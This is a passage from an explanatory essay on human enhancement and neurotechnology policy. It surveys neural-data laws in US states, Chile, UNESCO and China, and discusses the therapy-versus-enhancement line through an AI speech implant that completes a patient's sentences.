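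The same commenter points out that breeders have made chickens 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, which suggests that selection can push a trait very far. But many of those chickens are unhealthy. The commenter blames breeders for caring more about growth than health, and thinks people could choose differently. They might, but competition would tempt them to put the trait they were selecting for ahead of health, as the breeders did.

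The biggest problem with biological enhancement is time. The commenter estimated that enhanced embryos were 5 to 8 years away, and the children would then have to grow up. Even if superintelligence were delayed until 2040, as the AI Futures Project wants, the oldest of them would still be in primary school. Enhancing adults would be quicker but is probably harder. Biological enhancement may be safer than merging with machines, but it needs a pause of decades, with all the dangers of a long ban.

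MIRI does not rule out machines either. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* lists uploading and human augmentation among the things a delay could make possible. Schneider's doubts about consciousness and survival apply fully to uploading.

### What existing rules cover

Most existing rules protect data that devices take from the brain, and put few limits on what the devices do to it.

Colorado passed the first US state law protecting neural data in April 2024, with only one vote against it, according to Collins's (2026) testimony for the Neurorights Foundation. California, Montana, Connecticut, Vermont and Delaware have since passed their own. These laws generally treat neural data as sensitive, but they differ in what they cover. Colorado's applies only to data that somebody uses or intends to use for identification, according to Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*. Vermont's, which takes effect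 in 2028, covers the brain and spinal cord but not the nerves in the arm, so it may not apply to a wristband that picks up muscle signals. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) explains that Vermont's law also bars a company from using brain data for unrelated purposes, even if the customer has consented to its collection.

From January 2027, California will also bar employers from using AI tools to collect workers' neural data, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). An exception for safety could cover much of what employers do now. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reports that they often use devices that collect neural data to detect tiredness or lapses of attention, for example in truck drivers and miners.

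Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require the law to protect brain activity and information from it. Guido Girardi, a senator who championed the amendment, later bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and objected to the company keeping his brain data. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The case concerned privacy and consent, but the amendment also requires lawmakers to set conditions for using technology on people, so it could support limits on brain stimulation too.

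The United States has no federal law specifically on neural data. The proposed MIND Act would require the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to study such data, and would later restrict how federal agencies use devices that collect it. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), defines neurotechnology to include devices that stimulate the nervous system, and would have the commission recommend which uses should be illegal even with consent. It would not itself ban enhancement, and Congress had not advanced it by May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026).

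Two international or national texts address enhancement directly, though neither is binding. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation in November 2025 that opposes using neurotechnology to improve the performance of healthy children. UNESCO also asks governments to ban any direct or indirect pressure on people to enhance themselves, and any enhancement that undermines human dignity, identity or equal opportunity, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. A ban on pressure would be a good answer to Kurzweil's warning about people who decline to upgrade, if anyone could enforce it. Even after stopping employers from demanding implants, a government couldn't easily stop them from promoting whoever works fastest.

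China's *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024), from the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, call for moderation in enhancing healthy people and strict control of research that could affect normal thought. They also tell researchers not to replace or weaken human decision-making until the technology has proved better than humans and society has agreed to it. This exception could remove the protection when people most need it, because they are most likely to stop deciding for themselves when a machine decides better than they do. The section on enhancement covers only devices outside the body, so it is unclear what the guidelines would allow for implants in healthy people.

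A 2026 Vermont bill would originally have barred devices that act on the brain from bypassing people's conscious decisions without their consent, but legislators removed that part. The final version, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), recognises a right to protection from interventions in the mind but provides no penalty for violating it. An advisory council must recommend further protections by January 2027.

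For now, ordinary medical device law is probably the strongest barrier to enhancing healthy people with implants. The FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks, and brain surgery is hard to justify on someone who is well. European law also sets safety requirements for some brain stimulators sold for non-medical purposes, but it mentions only electrical, magnetic and electromagnetic ones, so an ultrasound device like the one Merge Labs hopes to build might fall outside them. These laws cover a device's safety for its user, but not the effects on everyone else if millions of people bought one.

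### Whether brain data needs its own laws

Anna Wexler, who studies the ethics of new technology at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the alarm about neural data is premature. In an article republished by SoylentNews (2026), she says such data can't yet reveal private thoughts, and that anything it can reveal today can also be learned by other means. A smartwatch, for instance, may detect stress from a person's pulse. She prefers laws that cover all inferences about people's mental states, whatever data they come from.

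Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, wants separate rules for brain data because she regards data about thoughts and feelings as the most intimate kind. She thinks legislators might agree on these rules even while they disagree about privacy in general. Colorado's nearly unanimous vote supports that view.

Wexler seems right about headsets, which can't read sentences. Her claim is less secure for implants, since Kunz and colleagues decoded some imagined speech that their participants had not been asked to produce. But very few people have such implants, and companies already draw conclusions about millions of people from ordinary data. Legislators could address both concerns by passing strict rules for implants now and broader rules on mental inferences. Delaware's new law goes some way towards this. It requires consent for neural data and protects conclusions drawn from other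 data if they reveal something sensitive, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026).

Farahany also argues for "cognitive liberty", a right to control one's own brain and be free from manipulation. This right goes well beyond privacy, since a company could keep a customer's brain data secret and still use it to change what the customer wants.

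### A speech implant that finishes sentences

An exemption for patients has to distinguish therapy, which restores a lost ability, from enhancement, which gives someone more than they had. A woman who has lost her speech to ALS might have an implant that decodes 50 words a minute, while people usually talk at about 150. An AI could bring her up to that speed by guessing how her sentences end, but it would then supply two of every three words.

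This is therapy by the usual definition, because she is ill and the device only brings her back to a normal speed. But the AI does part of her thinking, so she is merged more closely with a machine than a healthy person who moves a cursor with a headset. Jakesch and colleagues found that biased writing suggestions can shift people's opinions. She would have this assistant in every conversation, so her family might not know which opinions were hers.

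A ban on sentence completion would be cruel, but the law could require the device to show the user each suggestion and wait for her to accept it. If a patient needs 3 seconds to read and accept ten words that would take her 12 seconds to produce, she would still be four times as fast with the device. A healthy person, who can say ten words in 4 seconds, would save only one second. The rule would therefore preserve most of the benefit for patients while giving healthy people little reason to buy the device, unless they skipped the check.

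This wouldn't protect her completely. She might accept a sentence that was nearly right because correcting it was tiring, and after a few years she might not notice the difference. She should at least be able to turn the suggestions off without losing her voice, and to choose an assistant that learned from her own letters and messages. The company shouldn't be able to change the assistant's opinions without telling her.

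It therefore makes sense for patients to get implants first, because they have the most to gain from the surgery. But a diagnosis shouldn't determine how much of someone's thinking the software does. A patient who can't speak needs more protection than a healthy person from a device that speaks for her, because she may have no other way to say that it is wrong.
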